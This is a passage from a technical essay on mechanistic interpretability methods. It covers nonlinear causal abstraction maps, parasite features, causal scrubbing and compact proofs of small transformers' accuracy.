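For the input (0, 1), v is 1 and the output is 0. If we copy v = 0 from the input (0, 0), keep y = 1, and map back, the neurons become h1 = 0 XOR 1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every other exchange also matches the algorithm's prediction, so the algorithm scores 100% in a network that never computes an XOR. No linear map could achieve this, because XOR is not a linear function.

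*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match a network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The possible inputs must be countable, and different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Each possible output must also be reachable from some activation in every layer, and the network needs enough neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm a place. The map can then work like a lookup table, which identifies the input and picks an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

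Such maps can also be learned in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. The researchers trained neural networks as the maps and tested an algorithm for the Mary and John task on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm scored 100% even when the models had random weights.

Running the method on random weights exposes this failure immediately. (Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem on random networks, as section 8 described, whereas the subspace search of Saha and colleagues found almost nothing when they shuffled the answers.) Testing on new inputs also exposed the failure, because the learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

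### Restricting the map to linear functions

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which has some justification because the next layer's weights also act linearly on activations. In the largest model for which Sutter and colleagues trained maps, the linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy during training, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable that it represents nonlinearly. But it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, so a search limited to linear maps could miss real variables in some networks.

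Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requires only one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate, even if the network never uses the first to control the second. Unlike in the example by Makelov and colleagues (section 7), the direction that changes the output need not be dormant.

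One demonstration connected whether a sentence is about a man or a woman to whether its verb is singular or plural, although the two should be unrelated. In the language model Pythia 1B, exchanging the learned coordinate between such sentences shifted the model's preference between verbs like "is" and "are". The learned map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary distributed alignment search.

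That account of how a model chooses verbs is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible variable, the carried one in two-digit addition. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Such exchanges worked well along one coordinate, but removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

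The small drop isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal. The geometry provides further evidence, since sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. In the same analysis of ordinary subject-verb agreement, a single direction could serve both purposes. Exchanging a part shows that it can control the behaviour, but one also has to remove it to find out whether the network depends on it.

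### How far the examples reach

Even a circuit that passes these tests may describe only the examples used to find it. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the resulting circuit substantially.

Whether a decomposition passes a test can depend on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, with circuits made of neurons. The component circuits were consistent within a task, but circuits for unrelated tasks contained largely the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but not consistent. A researcher who tested only one of these properties could have approved either kind of circuit, depending on the property.

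### Accepting more than one description

Some researchers reply that an explanation needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make the same predictions. The two ways of dividing the addition network are compatible because they serve different purposes. Dividing the input weights by number is convenient for changing how the network processes one number, while dividing the neurons by frequency explains how it adds.

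A network can also have several circuits for the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several pathways in Llama 2 7B write the answer at the same time. In that case, an analysis that finds several circuits is correct, and reporting only one would be a mistake.

This reply doesn't cover all the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they deliberately looked for conflicting answers to one question, such as which set of gates computes XOR. Usefulness doesn't settle such conflicts either. The false carry variable is useful for changing the model's answers, but it is a wrong account of how the model adds.

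Researchers can also state the assumptions under which a decomposition is unique. The theorem on independent signals in section 2 works this way, and so does the argument for choosing A and B. The claim then depends on those assumptions, but other researchers can check them. In the matrix example, they could look for inputs that use both parts.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a stricter standard. An explanation has to specify which activations researchers can replace without changing the network's behaviour. For each part of the network, they pick another input that should give that part the same value according to the explanation, and copy the activation from that input. For parts that should be irrelevant, they can use any input. They then make all the replacements together and measure how much of the network's performance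 remains.

The two-neuron layer from section 1 shows how this differs from ordinary ablation. Suppose someone claims that h1 alone carries the signal a. We then take h2 from an unrelated input with signals a′ and b′, and the usual formula for a returns

(a + b + a′ − b′)/2.

The error has variance σ², which equals the signal's variance and is twice the error variance from setting h2 to zero. The correct claim, that the direction (1, 1)/√2 carries a, passes the same test with no error, because replacing the activity along the perpendicular direction changes b but not a.

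In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another network checks whether parentheses balance. The method requires a much more complete explanation, and it takes more computation because each part that the explanation treats separately needs its own replacement activation.

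Passing scrubbing isn't sufficient either. The claim that everything in the network matters passes automatically because it allows no replacements, so scrubbing has to be paired with a measure of how much the explanation simplifies the network. Scrubbing also relies on random replacements, which can miss rare but damaging combinations like those the adversary found in section 8.

### Compact proofs

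A proof covers every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to any number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

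The researchers then wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. Without an explanation, the programs must run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. An explanation allows shortcuts. For example, the order of the numbers hardly affects these networks' outputs, so the programs can check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For anything the explanation leaves out, they use the values that would lower accuracy the most.

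| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than testing every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees far more than the 1.6% accuracy expected from guessing, but not enough to show that the network is reliable. Some other short proofs guaranteed only 0.0003%.

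Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to small, leftover parts of the weights with no recognisable structure. Since nobody knows how these parts combine, a proof has to cover the case where the errors they cause all add up. Even if the errors mostly cancel in practice, like the noise from unused circuits in section 8, allowing for this worst case can make the guarantee useless.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. But compact proofs don't identify the parts when several descriptions are equally short. For example, multiplying an input by the matrix W takes 10,000 multiplications in full and 2,000 if W is factored into A and B. Infinitely many choices of A and B give the same W with the same number of multiplications, so a proof that exploits the low rank of W would be just as short with the wrong pair.

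### Computations without a short description

All this assumes that there is a simpler description to find. Some computations may have no description much shorter than the computation itself, and for arbitrary lists this is almost certainly true. A table that assigns one of three sports to each of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,377 bits. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ of the possible tables has a description even 100 bits shorter, because there aren't enough short descriptions. The factual lookup that was hard to explain in section 3 may be an example.

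A list that follows no rule can still have separable parts. In a table of athletes and their sports, one can correct a single athlete's sport without changing the other entries. The list is also tiny compared with the millions of weights in the layers that implement it, so a description can be much shorter than the network even if it can't be shorter than the list. The sceptic must also argue that the way the network stores and retrieves the list is irreducible.

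The leftovers in the compact proofs give some support to a moderate version of this view, because they seem to follow no rule of their own, even though one short rule explains most of what those networks do. However, failing to find a shorter description doesn't show that none exists, since no general procedure can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Finding a short description can refute the sceptic for one network at a time, as the formula for modular addition did.
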